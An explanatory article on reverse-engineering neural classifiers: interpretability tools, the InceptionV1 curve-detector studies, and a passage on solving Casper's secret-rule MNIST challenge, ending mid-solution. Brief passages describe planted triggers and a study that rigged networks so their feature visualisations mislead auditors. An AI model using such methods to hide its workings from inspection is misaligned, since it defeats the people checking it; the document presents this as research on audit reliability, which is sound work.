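# Reverse-engineering trained classifiers with combined methods, and how prior knowledge of the data limits generality

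## What decoding a classifier means, and the tools for it

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might sort emails into "spam" and "not spam", or photographs into a thousand kinds of object. Most modern classifiers use a neural network. Developers choose its architecture and training procedure and supply examples labelled with their correct classes, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs mostly match the labels. Because nobody writes the network's rules, even a network that works very well comes without an explanation of how it works. Decoding, or reverse-engineering, a classifier means working out that explanation from the network itself.

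Mechanistic interpretability is the field that attempts this. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse engineering into three steps: break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, then test the hypothesis and go back if it fails. It contrasts this with a second approach, in which the researcher starts from a concept, such as fur, and looks for a part of the network that corresponds to it. Actual investigations tend to mix the two. They also tend to start with considerable knowledge of the data or the task, and it is often unclear how much of a success is due to the method and how much to that knowledge.

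### From input to label

A network receives its input as a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel, and processes it in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the incoming numbers by its own weights, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The number that comes out is the unit's activation. For a whole layer at once,

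$$h = \sigma(Wx + b),$$

where $x$ is the input, $W$ holds the weights, $b$ the biases, $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function and $h$ is the list of activations. The next layer does the same to $h$.

The last layer outputs one score per class, called a logit, and the network's label is the class with the highest logit. With two classes, the label depends only on the sign of the logit difference, which is one class's logit minus the other's. The logit difference is a more useful measure than the label because it also captures changes too small to flip the label. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, uses the logit difference to score explanations.

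Transformers, the architecture behind language models, also make it convenient to ask how much each component contributed to the final result. Their layers contain attention heads, which move information between positions in a sequence, and blocks of ordinary units (MLPs), which process each position separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), explains that each of these components adds its output to a running total, so the final result is close to a plain sum of their outputs.

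A very small network is enough to show what the tools do. It has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each either 0 or 1. Two hidden units copy them, so $h_1 = x_1$ and $h_2 = x_2$. The logit difference is

$$d = 2h_1 - 1.$$

When $x_1$ is 1, the difference is +1 and the network outputs class A; when $x_1$ is 0, the difference is −1 and it outputs class B. The second input affects the hidden layer but not the output. Anyone can see this from the weights, so the exercise only makes sense if we pretend that there are too many weights to inspect and that we have to work out the network's behavior through experiments.

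### What counts as having decoded it

People use "decoding" to mean at least three different things. The least ambitious is predicting the network's labels with a written rule or a second model. Success is measured by agreement, the share of inputs on which the explanation, or an altered copy of the network, gives the same label as the original network. Agreement differs from accuracy, which compares labels with the true ones. If a network mislabels a tenth of its inputs, an explanation that agrees with it perfectly makes the same errors.

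A more demanding goal is to describe the mechanism, the computation that the trained network uses to turn an input into a class. Barez and colleagues distinguish the two goals by the evidence each uses. A behavioural study treats the network as a black box and examines input-output pairs from a finite test set, whereas a mechanistic study examines the activations and the parameters that produce them.

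The labelling function is the rule that produced the training labels, which the network may or may not have learned. Suppose somebody labelled the toy network's training examples by $x_2$, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ happened to agree in every example. Training could easily produce the network above, with perfect accuracy on its training data but no trace of the rule "look at $x_2$" in its mechanism. Studying the network alone could not reveal that rule, so recovering a labelling function always requires the extra assumption that the network learned it, at least approximately.

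Conversely, researchers can know the labelling function completely without knowing how a network computes it. In a well-known case, researchers chose modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, and trained a small transformer on it. The network learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which, as Sharkey and colleagues note, researchers understood only in retrospect.

In ordinary image classifiers, the gap between rule and mechanism usually takes the form of a spurious signal, an input feature that predicts the label in training but has no real connection to the task. Sharkey and colleagues cite networks that identify fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. A trigger is a spurious signal planted deliberately, an input pattern that makes a network output a class chosen by whoever planted it.

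### Looking at activations

Principal component analysis (PCA) has the fewest requirements. The researcher runs the network on a set of inputs, which need no labels, records a layer's activations, and computes the few directions along which they vary most. Jeffrey Elman used PCA in 1991 to follow the internal state of a small recurrent network as it processed a sentence word by word. Barez and colleagues include this work in their history of the field.

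On the toy network, with all four inputs equally common, PCA finds that $h_1$ and $h_2$ vary independently, each with a variance of 0.25. This is correct but not very useful, because PCA doesn't use information about what the next layer does with the activations. If we keep only the inputs where $x_1$ and $x_2$ agree, the only activation patterns left are (0, 0) and (1, 1). All the variance then lies along the diagonal between them, so PCA returns one direction that blends the two units, even though the network has not changed.

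PCA also cannot return more directions than a layer has units. Many researchers suspect that networks represent far more features than that, by letting features share units as long as few are active at once (the superposition hypothesis). The sparse autoencoder is the main response. It is a small model trained on activations to split them into many features, few of which are active at once. An encoder turns the activations $h$ into a much longer list $z$, a decoder rebuilds an approximation $\hat h$ from $z$, and training minimises

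$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

The first term penalises bad reconstruction and the second penalises activity in $z$, with $\lambda$ setting the balance. Each entry of $z$ is a candidate feature, which a person or a language model tries to name by looking at the inputs that activate it.

Training a sparse autoencoder takes a large body of data, and the features it learns depend on which data is used. Sharkey and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders fitted to a language model's activations on general text mostly lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those fitted on chat transcripts had one. On the toy network with agreeing inputs, a single diagonal feature reconstructs everything perfectly, so separating $x_1$ from $x_2$ would not improve the reconstruction. The features may also not be the units the network computes with. Mueller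 and colleagues found them no better than plain neurons for locating the variables that drive a language model's answers, and a method that used labelled supervision did best. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, takes a similar view that a feature can be a useful predictor without being a variable the network uses.

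The same caution applies even more to probes. A probe is a small, often linear model trained to predict a chosen property from a network's activations. Training it requires labelled examples, so someone must first have thought of the property. A probe on the toy network's hidden layer predicts $x_2$ with 100% accuracy by taking the value of $h_2$, even though $x_2$ doesn't affect any label.

This also happens outside contrived examples. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For some networks they kept only sentence pairs with main verbs in the past tense, so that tense could not help. A probe still read tense from one such network with 78% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing and 80% for a network of the same type trained on an equal amount of ordinary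 data. Much of the tense information came from pretrained word representations. When the networks learned their word representations from scratch, both networks' accuracies fell to around 63%.

Their artificial tasks come even closer to the toy case. A network had to determine whether two strings began with the same letter. In one version, the experimenters inserted a *c* into both strings whenever the answer was yes, so checking for the *c* worked as well as comparing the first letters. The probe detected the *c* well above chance, but it also did so when they inserted the *c* at random.

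Researchers control for this by, for example, training the same probe on random labels to see how much it can learn by itself. These controls calibrate the probe's accuracy but don't show whether the network uses the information. A probe's failure is also hard to interpret. *Excess Separability* (2026) states the consensus that a negative result from a linear probe shows only that the property is not *linearly* readable at the chosen place in the network.

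### Changing activations

To find out what a network uses, one has to interfere with it. Ablation replaces a unit's activation with another value and records what changes. In the toy network, setting $h_2$ to zero changes no label. Setting $h_1$ to zero makes the logit difference −1 for every input, so the two inputs with $x_1 = 1$, half of the total, switch from class A to class B. The probe and the ablation give opposite impressions of $h_2$, and the ablation is the one to trust about the network's mechanism.

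Ablation needs a replacement value, and the choice affects the result. Zero is the simplest, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that it is arbitrary for the network and not necessarily a neutral state. A popular alternative is the unit's mean over some set of inputs. Others are its value on another input (resample ablation) and the constant that keeps the network's loss lowest (optimal ablation). On the toy network, the mean of $h_1$ is 0.5, which gives a logit difference of exactly zero and therefore no label. Resampling, like zero ablation, changes half the labels on average, but which labels change varies each time.

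Mean and resample ablation depend on the data. They delete only information that varies across the chosen inputs and leave whatever is constant. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) considers this an advantage, since it lets a researcher isolate a narrow task. But it can also hide a unit's effect. If every available input has $x_1 = 1$, the mean of $h_1$ is 1, so replacing $h_1$ with its mean changes nothing, and a unit that decides every label appears to have no effect. Zero ablation would flip every label.

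Redundancy can also make a used unit look idle. If the toy network had a third unit $h_3$ that also copied $x_1$, and the output depended on the larger of $h_1$ and $h_3$, ablating either one alone would change nothing. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe both this problem and its opposite, in which an intervention changes the answer through a pathway that was previously inactive, so a successful edit points to the wrong mechanism.

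Even so, ablation can settle questions that observation cannot. Take again the case where $x_1$ and $x_2$ agree in all available data. At least four simple rules then fit every example, and they part ways only on inputs that nobody has:

| Input ($x_1$, $x_2$) | In the data? | Network | "$x_1$" | "$x_2$" | "both" | "either" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | yes | B | B | B | B | B |
| (1, 1) | yes | A | A | A | A | A |
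| (1, 0) | no | A | A | B | B | A |
| (0, 1) | no | B | B | A | B | A |

Each rule agrees with the network on 100% of the available data. Over all four inputs, agreement drops to 50% for the rule "$x_2$" and to 75% for "both" and "either". More examples of the same sort would never reveal these differences, but ablation does. Zeroing $h_1$ changes half the labels and zeroing $h_2$ changes none, so the output depends on $h_1$. To show that $h_1$ copies $x_1$, we must also read the first layer's weights or override one input while holding the other fixed. Zeroing a unit or overriding an input puts the network into a state that its data never produced. The toy network still gives sensible outputs in such states, but a large one may not, which is the standing objection to crude replacement values.

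### Testing a whole explanation

Causal scrubbing, which the AI safety group Redwood Research introduced in 2022, attempts to test whether a complete account of a mechanism is right, which ablating units one by one does not do. According to *Causal Scrubbing*, a researcher must first specify which parts of the network matter, what each one represents, and how they feed into one another. The procedure then simultaneously makes every activation swap that should be harmless if this hypothesis is right, and measures how much of the behaviour remains.

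One hypothesis about the toy network is that $h_1$ carries $x_1$ and $h_2$ is irrelevant. If so, we should be able to replace $h_1$ with its value on any input that has the same $x_1$, and $h_2$ with its value on any input at all, without changing the labels. When we do this, no label changes. Another hypothesis is that $h_2$ carries $x_2$ and $h_1$ is irrelevant, which would let us replace $h_1$ with its value on a random input. When we do that, the labels match the originals only half the time, which is no better than guessing.

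Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. They already had an explanation of this network that looked good from earlier work. They scored explanations on a scale where 100% is the performance of the intact network and 0% is the result of shuffling the labels. A version that named three important attention heads and described how two of them got their information scored 88%. The full explanation, which also described how the third head got its information, scored 72%. This showed that the explanation was roughly right but incomplete, which the earlier ad hoc checks had not made clear.

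The test still depends on its data. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ always agree, the false hypothesis "$h_1$ carries $x_2$" allows the same swaps as the true one and gets a perfect score. Redwood Research list this among the method's limitations. Causal scrubbing also doesn't supply the hypothesis. Buck Shlegeris, one of its authors, later judged that its main contribution had been negative results about how faithful existing explanations were, and the group stopped working on interpretability some months after that.

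### Generating inputs

Feature visualisation works in the other direction, from a unit to the inputs that activate it. An optimisation algorithm starts from noise or a neutral image and adjusts the input step by step to activate a chosen unit or direction strongly. In the toy network, the logit difference rises by 2 for each increase of 1 in $x_1$ and does not depend on $x_2$. The algorithm therefore increases $x_1$ indefinitely, unless it is constrained to inputs between 0 and 1, and leaves $x_2$ at its starting value.

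Images pose the same difficulty on a larger scale. An unconstrained search tends to produce high-frequency noise that means nothing to a human viewer. Researchers usually address this by building in assumptions about photographs, such as that neighbouring pixels are similar and extreme values are rare. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) surveys these methods. The resulting images are far more recognisable, partly because the assumptions themselves make them look like photographs. Nobody has an equivalent set of assumptions ready for a network that classifies blood-test results or random bit strings.

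The pictures themselves may also be misleading. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built networks whose visualisations show arbitrary patterns unrelated to how the networks treat natural images. They also found that unmanipulated networks process visualisations very differently from ordinary inputs. The simplest check is to look up the real inputs that activate the unit most, but this requires a dataset, and the answer may depend on which one is used. Sharkey and colleagues describe a study of the language model BERT in which annotators gave the same direction very different meanings when the example sentences came from different sources.

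Combining methods is useful in practice because each one leaves something out. PCA, sparse autoencoders and visualisations can reveal candidate features, but they don't show that the network uses them. Ablation shows whether the network uses a unit, but not what the unit represents. Causal scrubbing can test an explanation, but someone has to come up with the explanation first. The methods also fail for different reasons, so if a feature appears in a visualisation, in real examples and under ablation, all three results are unlikely to be wrong, though a quirk of the dataset could still distort two of them.

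### What investigators know beforehand

Most of these requirements are forms of prior knowledge, and three kinds matter here. Data knowledge means knowing what typical inputs look like, from the training set or similar data. Task knowledge means knowing what the developers trained the network to do. A hint is information about where to look or what to look for, such as which layer is suspicious or that the network contains a trigger.

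PCA, sparse autoencoders, and mean and resample ablation all require data knowledge, and feature visualisation requires a little. To use probing, a researcher must name a property to look for, which usually comes from task knowledge or a hint. Someone who knows that a network sorts fish by species will probe for fins and stripes, but has no particular reason to probe for fingers. Tests of explanation methods on unknown shortcuts try to measure this weakness.

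Prior knowledge can also enter through the choice of problem. Sharkey and colleagues observe that research on circuits, the subnetworks responsible for particular behaviours, begins with tasks defined by humans, and that researchers have deliberately picked tasks that are easy to define and study. They call this "streetlight interpretability", after the man who looks for his keys under the streetlight because that is where he can see, and report that attempts on arbitrary circuits have been less successful. Results on the chosen tasks therefore probably overstate how well the same methods would work on behaviours that weren't chosen for being easy to study.

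A blinded test, in which the organisers know the answer but the investigators do not, removes only part of this advantage. In a public challenge to find a digit classifier's secret labelling rule, for example, the solvers still knew that the inputs were digits.

A procedure is general here if it would still work on a network for which a given kind of knowledge is missing. Success on fifty image classifiers, each with its dataset available, is little evidence that a procedure would work on a network without one. A procedure can also be general with respect to one kind of knowledge but not another. PCA needs no task knowledge but depends entirely on inputs, while zero ablation needs no typical value for a unit but still needs inputs on which to observe the effect. Reading the toy network's weights is the most general procedure because it requires no data, task knowledge or hint, but it stops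 being feasible by eye after a few dozen weights.

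## Curve detectors in an ImageNet classifier

In 2020 and 2021 a team at OpenAI reverse-engineered part of InceptionV1, a 2014 network that sorts photographs into the thousand classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. The part they studied has around 50,000 weights, far too many to understand just by looking at them. The team argued that ten units in 3b, one of the network's earlier layers, each detect curves at a particular orientation. They did not explain how the network arrives at a label.

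InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so each unit applies the same filter across the image. This gives a separate activation at every position, and each activation depends only on a patch of the image. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes units that respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels. Nobody designed these units to detect curves; they emerged from training that only corrected the network's labeling errors.

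Researchers disagreed at the time about whether units in neural networks track anything a person could put into words. A unit that seems to detect curves might really respond to something that accompanies curves in photographs, or it might respond to both curves and something unrelated. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) therefore divides the claim into four: curves themselves cause the activation; curves of any radius, colour or texture do so; the units have no meaningful secondary function; and the ten units together cover all orientations.

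### Optimised images and photographs

Whenever the team optimised an image to activate one of the ten units, they got a curve. Everything in such an image is there because it raised the activation, so the curve must help cause the activation. They still got curves after adding a term that rewards variety, which is evidence against a mixed unit. For a mixed unit such as InceptionV1's 4e:55, which responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, that term would be expected to turn up more than one of these.

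An optimised image shows only what activates a unit most, though, and the unit could behave quite differently at ordinary activations. The team therefore sampled ImageNet photographs from across the full range of activations of a single unit, 3b:379. They concentrated on one unit because some of the work was manual. Before ReLU removes the negative values, the unit's activation averages about −200 and is positive in just 11% of cases. The highest activations came from curves like the one in the optimised image, and weaker ones came from curves that were too flat or slightly rotated. Activations near zero came mostly from straight lines and images without arcs. The most negative values came from curves more than 45 degrees away from the unit's orientation.

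Many of the top photographs showed clocks. To check that 3b:379 was not a clock detector, the team calculated what each unit in the previous layer, 3a, had contributed. Before ReLU, an activation is a weighted sum, so each unit's contribution is its activation times its weight. The team used feature visualisation to turn these contributions into pictures, which showed the curves in the photographs.

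Nick Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing their activations, into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves facing another way. The labels separated cleanly by activation. But high activations are rare, and after accounting for this, most of the images that count as curves fall in the range where the unit responds weakly or not at all. The team attributed this partly to labelling errors and partly to the rarity of clear curves, and didn't publish a precision-recall curve. Instead they weighted each activation level by its size as well as its frequency, to estimate roughly how much it influences later layers. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total.

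That is the least convincing number in the study. The team attributed the other 45% to labelling errors and noise, with some reason. Cammarata was seeing afterimages after looking at hundreds of curves, and the contribution pictures showed faint curves in many photographs that he had labelled as unrelated. But those pictures are built from 3a units that detect lines and smaller curves, so they would probably look somewhat curved whatever the photograph contained.

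### Drawn curves and rotated photographs

The team drew curves of varying radius and orientation, because photographs don't come with measurements of either. Some simple drawings activated a unit up to 24 standard deviations above its average on ImageNet. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference, so the units don't depend on the lighting and textures that curved objects tend to have.

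The team also used the drawings to test whether the units detect any shape with the right tilt, since they tolerate a wide range of radii and even respond somewhat to straight edges, which are curves of infinite radius. The team drew angles made of two straight lines and found that a unit responded when either line lay along the tangent of its curve. The response was strongest where the whole angle most resembled that curve. When the team rounded off the corner in steps, the strongest response grew with every step, so roundness matters as well as tilt.

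Barely visible changes to a drawing could shift the activation by several standard deviations. "Detects curves" is a good description of the units on the whole, but not a reliable guide to their response to a particular image.

To find out whether the ten units formed a family, the team rotated photographs that activated one of them. As a photograph turned, that unit's activation gradually fell while the activation of the unit with the next orientation rose. Ten unrelated detectors, for wheels, cups and so on, would not show this pattern. A plot of the responses by angle had two large gaps and some smaller ones, so the ten units did not cover every orientation. The team noted that the layer also contains "double curve" units, which respond to two very different orientations and help to fill the gaps.

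### Reading the weights and writing new ones

To find out how the units work, the team looked at the weights between the early curve detectors in 3a and the full ones in 3b. Each connection is a 5 × 5 grid of weights, one for each relative position. When the two units have similar orientations, the positive weights trace out a curve, with small negative or zero weights around it. The 3b unit therefore adds up evidence for short curves that lie along one longer curve. When the orientations are opposite, the weights along the curve are negative.

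The grids rotate with the orientation of the unit, so understanding one detector mostly means understanding the other nine. Earlier layers have similar symmetries as they build lines from edges and early curves from lines. This repetition reduces the amount to be understood by a factor of about fifty, and without it, understanding 50,000 weights would have been hopeless.

A unit that responded to curves only by coincidence would not have weights like these. Olah and colleagues also saw no pattern in the weights that suggested another cause of activation. However, they didn't understand the role of many small weights, and their grids ignore one ReLU between the layers. In the next layer, units that take input from the curve detectors respond to circles, spirals and curved surfaces, as one would expect if their inputs detect curves.

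An account read off the weights could leave out a step without anyone noticing. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, tested their account by setting a new network's weights by hand, without copying the original weights. The rebuilt units responded to drawn curves much as the original units did across a range of radii and orientations, but handled colours and textures less well. Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, treats the project as an example of how scientists explain mechanisms in biology, by taking the system apart, assigning functions to the parts, and trying to rebuild it.

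This shows that the algorithm is enough to detect curves, but a comparison on drawn curves cannot reveal whether the original units also respond to other things. Olah and colleagues conceded that such responses remained possible in rare cases.

### What the team brought with them

The team had the network's training images and knew the concept of a curve before they started. They wrote in *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) that biologists had already found curve detectors in the visual cortex of animals, and that it is easy to guess how to build them from edge detectors. They also chose units that already looked interpretable, were close to the input and were easy to test with drawings, so critics could complain that researchers pick easy targets. By their own account, they understood the basics at first glance. They had planned to spend a week on the family but spent months, so nearly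 all the effort went into confirming and refining an idea they already had.

The kinds of evidence differ in how much they depend on this knowledge:

| Evidence | Needs ImageNet images? | Needs the idea of a curve in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised images | no | no |
| Strongly activating photographs | yes | no |
| Hand labels | yes | yes |
| Drawn curves and angles | only to set the scale | yes |
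| Rotated photographs | yes | yes, and the idea that orientation matters |
| Weights | no | needs names for the units in the layer before |
| Hand-written circuit | no | yes, and a full algorithm |

The team also found units they hadn't expected, called high-low frequency detectors. These respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and coarse detail on the other, probably as a clue to where an object ends and a blurred background begins. They confused the team at first, but the same methods worked on them with small changes. So researchers don't need to have a concept in mind beforehand, provided that somebody can recognise it in the pictures. That recognition depends heavily on optimised images and strongly activating photographs, both of which later research cast doubt on. They are the only two items in the table that could suggest curves to a person who had never thought of them.

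### One unit, several meanings

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) looked for the sentences that most activate individual units in BERT, a language model. Among questions from the website Quora, the top sentences for unit 221 of the last layer were about the meaning of songs. Among passages from Wikipedia, the top sentences began with the date of a historical event, and among sentences from novels, they described people taking an object out of a pocket or briefcase. A researcher with only one of these datasets would have had little reason to doubt the pattern they found.

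Unit 221 is not unusual. Annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set was drawn at random or held the sentences that most activated a unit or direction. Both annotators found a pattern for 80% of the units, compared with 14% of the random draws, and units had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets. But they also found patterns for 82% of random directions in activation space, so a clear pattern in the top examples is hardly evidence that a unit is a meaningful part of the network.

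The cause seems to be mainly geometric. Each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, and sentences that lie close together there tend to be similar. The sentences farthest along any direction are therefore likely to be neighbours and to have something in common, whether or not the direction encodes it. Some annotators also saw patterns more readily than others, averaging from under 0.6 to 1.6 per direction. Some directions did keep a meaning across all four datasets, with the frequency of certain words rising or falling steadily along a unit, but this held for only 1.9% of unit-word pairs, compared with 23% to 30% in any single dataset.

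This problem affects the curve detectors less than unit 221. Cammarata's team sampled the whole range of activations, and the evidence from drawn curves and from the weights hardly depends on which photographs one analyses. They had also seen curve detectors in networks with other architectures and in networks trained on Places365, a collection of pictures of places, though Olah and colleagues called this evidence anecdotal. The 11% and 55% figures, however, describe a unit on ImageNet and would be different for another set of photographs.

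### When an optimised image misleads

Geirhos and colleagues showed that feature visualisation can be made misleading, using InceptionV1 itself. They added a small classifier that tells photographs from optimised images with over 99% accuracy, and used its output to switch how a unit behaves. One modified unit responds to feathers in photographs, but its visualisation shows a doughnut. Modifying the whole last layer this way lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

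This is a concern for an outsider auditing somebody else's network, but nobody had doctored the network that Cammarata's team studied, so a test on the ordinary InceptionV1 is more relevant here. Geirhos and colleagues visualised the units of the last layer, each of which stands for a known class, and compared the activations that these images produced throughout the network with those produced by photographs. In the first two thirds of the layers, the activations from a visualised cat resembled those from cat photographs no more than the activations from photographs of another class did. The similarity rose only in the last third.

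This result doesn't carry over directly to 3b, which has only a few layers before it, but it does weaken the argument that optimised images show what causes a unit to activate. Such an image shows that a curve can activate the unit, but photographs might activate it through a different path in the network. Ruling that out requires the contribution pictures and the weights.

They also proved a general limit. A visualisation tells us, at best, where a unit's activation $f$ is highest and lowest and what those two values are. Guessing the midpoint for every other input gives an error of at most half the range. For neural networks in general, no cleverer rule is guaranteed to do better. Whatever rule we use to turn a visualisation into predictions $\hat f$, some network has exactly the same visualisation and

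$$\max_x \lvert f(x) - \hat f(x) \rvert \ge \frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}.$$

Guarantees are possible only with strong prior knowledge, for example that $f$ is a linear function of a single number. Real units may be much better behaved than the theorem's worst case, but one would have to establish that by other means. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to explore hypotheses but not to confirm them, whereas Cammarata's team had used them for both.

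### The missing detectors

The gaps between the orientations remained until 2024. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers, using activations from ImageNet photographs. For layer 3b, she used only the branch where the curve detectors are concentrated. She then tested the resulting features on the same kind of drawn curves the first team had used. Some features closely matched the known units, and others responded to orientations in the gaps, which no single unit had covered.

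The autoencoder split one of the double curve units into two ordinary curve detectors and another double one. Gorton suspected that the remaining double feature was a failure of the autoencoder, so she trained two more autoencoders with a heavier penalty on activity. As the penalty increased, the double feature shrank and the two single curves grew. This supports her suspicion, but it also means the number of curve detectors depends partly on a setting the researcher chooses. She describes the work as a very early report based on examples, not a systematic test.

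The first team was right to look for curve detectors, but their list was incomplete. They searched only among single units, and the missing detectors were spread over several. The gap was noticeable only to someone who expected a curve detector at every angle. With a less familiar family of features, the ten units they found could easily have passed for the whole set.

### Image models in 2025 and 2026

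Recent work goes further and questions whether there are separate curve detectors at all. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, a paper with Cammarata among its authors, model an activation as a sum of a few points,

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} m_i, \qquad m_i \in \mathcal{M}_i,$$

where each $\mathcal{M}_i$ is a low-dimensional surface (a manifold) that stands for one concept, and $S$ is the small set of concepts present. An ordinary sparse autoencoder assigns each feature a single direction and tends to cut such a surface into pieces. Their method groups directions into blocks. Only a few blocks may be active at once, but within a block any combination is allowed. On artificial data with known surfaces, the blocks recovered 93% to 97% of the variance of each surface, compared with about 53% for a standard sparse autoencoder.

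Researchers found that the curve units in InceptionV1 all read from one continuous curve manifold. If so, the units reported in 2020 and the features reported in 2024 are samples from that manifold at different orientations, and the number of curve detectors in the network depends on how finely orientation is divided.

Newer image classifiers are often vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and process them much as a language model processes words. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of three such models and named about 6,600 features by hand. They again found curve detectors, which together covered all angles. One was built from colour contrasts, then lines, then simpler curves, much like those in InceptionV1. This is better evidence than the first team had that curve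 detectors don't depend on one architecture, although the researchers knew from the earlier work what to look for.

They also connected features to labels, which was not a goal of the curve studies. For a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the important features in the early layers respond to green, those in the middle layers to round shapes and then round fruit, and a later one only to Granny Smiths. To test these explanations, they kept the chosen features, replaced the others with their median activations, and measured how much of the score for the correct class remained. The explanations averaged 94%, 85% and 82% for the three models across different explanation sizes, where 0% is the result of replacing everything and 100% is the intact model's result. Explanations made of single units averaged 61%, 43% and 32%.

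These explanations average over the patches of the image and skip the attention heads, so they don't explain how information gets from one patch to another. People still have to name the features, and Kim and colleagues consider automatic naming much harder for images than for language. As a practical test, they looked for spurious signals in seven ImageNet classes where other researchers had already reported one, such as the graffiti that often appears on freight cars. Removing the feature responsible made the model better at telling a freight car from graffiti alone, and repairs of this kind left overall accuracy almost unchanged.

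## A digit classifier with a secret labelling rule

Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, was one of the critics who complained that interpretability researchers chose easy targets. He thought the curve study was thorough but had shown its methods to be useful only for the very simple task of characterising curve detectors. More generally, he objected that researchers studied small problems of their own choosing, rarely explained the choice, and could usually guess the mechanism before they started. Developers use neural networks for problems whose solutions nobody can write down, so a method that works when the answer is easy to guess may not help find a hidden fault in a system that matters.

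In February 2023, Casper set two challenges. For each, he trained a small network on a secret labelling rule and asked others to recover the rule from the network. One network labels pictures, and the other, a transformer, labels pairs of numbers. Casper wrote in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* (2023) that a solution would be one of the first clear cases of people using mechanistic interpretability to solve a problem that nobody had selected for being solvable that way.

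### What the solvers received

The picture classifier is a small convolutional network that sorts images of handwritten digits into two classes rather than identifying the digit. The images come from MNIST, a standard collection of 28×28-pixel greyscale digits. Casper made up a rule that puts about half of the images in class 1 and the rest in class 0, labelled 50,000 images with it, and trained the network on them.

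Solvers got the trained network and could download the MNIST images, but they didn't get Casper's labels. He gave them four hints: the labels are binary, the network labels 95.58% of the test images correctly, one sentence is enough to describe the labelling function, and a certain image of a handwritten 1 "may be helpful".

To win, an entry had to contain a program for the labelling function and a mechanistic explanation with evidence for it. Casper allowed any method, including working out the rule without looking inside the network and then using it to find the mechanism. He and Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, promised to donate $750 to charity for each challenge solved.

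The solvers knew everything about the data and had one strong hint, but they knew almost nothing about the task. They also knew that the network made mistakes. Casper expected people to object that this was unfair, since a rule the network never fully learned might be impossible to find in it. He replied that this was the point, because real networks seldom learn a neat solution.

### A plot shaped like a V

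Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn worked on the challenge at a hackathon and published their solution, *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges*, on 9 May 2023 under Heimersheim's username, StefanHex. They describe a network with two convolutional layers that turn the image into 400 numbers, followed by a layer of 200 units and two output units that give the logits.

They started at the output, where the logit difference is a weighted sum of the 200 activations $h_j$:

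$$d = \sum_{j=1}^{200} (w_{1j} - w_{0j})\, h_j + (b_1 - b_0).$$

Here $w_{1j}$ and $w_{0j}$ are the weights from unit $j$ to the two outputs, and $b_1$ and $b_0$ are the biases. Subtracting the class 0 weights from the class 1 weights therefore gives a single direction in the space of activations, and each component of that direction measures how much the corresponding unit pushes an image towards class 1.

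Next they ran the network on the MNIST images and applied PCA to the 200 activations. Two directions accounted for about 90% of the variance. When they plotted the images along these two directions, nearly all the points lay on two straight lines that met in a V. They then coloured each point by the network's label and found class 0 at the corner of the V and class 1 along both arms.

This plot already shows most of the answer's structure. An image can be far from the corner along one arm or the other, but hardly ever along both. That suggests there are two kinds of evidence for class 1 that don't occur together, and that class 0 images have neither. The two PCA directions are less meaningful because each mixes the two kinds of evidence. The first shows which arm an image is on, and the second shows how far it is from the corner. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn noticed this and used a quick regression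 to fit a line to each arm, which gave them directions that each correspond to one kind of evidence.

They still didn't know what the arms stood for. They tried feature visualisation on the logit difference, the PCA directions and the arm directions, and none of the images was very clear. The logit difference image was probably unclear because two incompatible kinds of image both raise the difference, so there is no single pattern for the optimisation to find.

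Visualising all 200 units one at a time worked better. Most of the recognisable images showed either a 1 or an "anti-1", the same shape with the sign reversed, as in a photographic negative. When Heimersheim and Hobbhahn checked which units made up the arm directions, they found that only a few mattered, and that these were the ones with the recognisable images. The units behind the right arm showed a 1, and those behind the left arm showed an anti-1.

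Kola Ayonrinde, whom they thank in the post, pointed out that all the units that mattered pushed towards class 1 at their typical activations. This was also unusual, since one would normally expect some units to push towards each class. It fitted the idea that class 0 is everything else.

### Trying the inverse

The visualisations suggested that the network was measuring how much an image looks like a 1. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn therefore put the hint image on the PCA plot. It was the furthest point on the right arm.

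The researchers next looked at the furthest point on the left arm, but that image was a 0 and didn't help. They went back to the visualisations, noticed again that the left-arm units looked like negatives of a 1, and eventually tried the negative of the hint image, which they made by subtracting it from an all-white image. This negative matched the left-arm direction perfectly.

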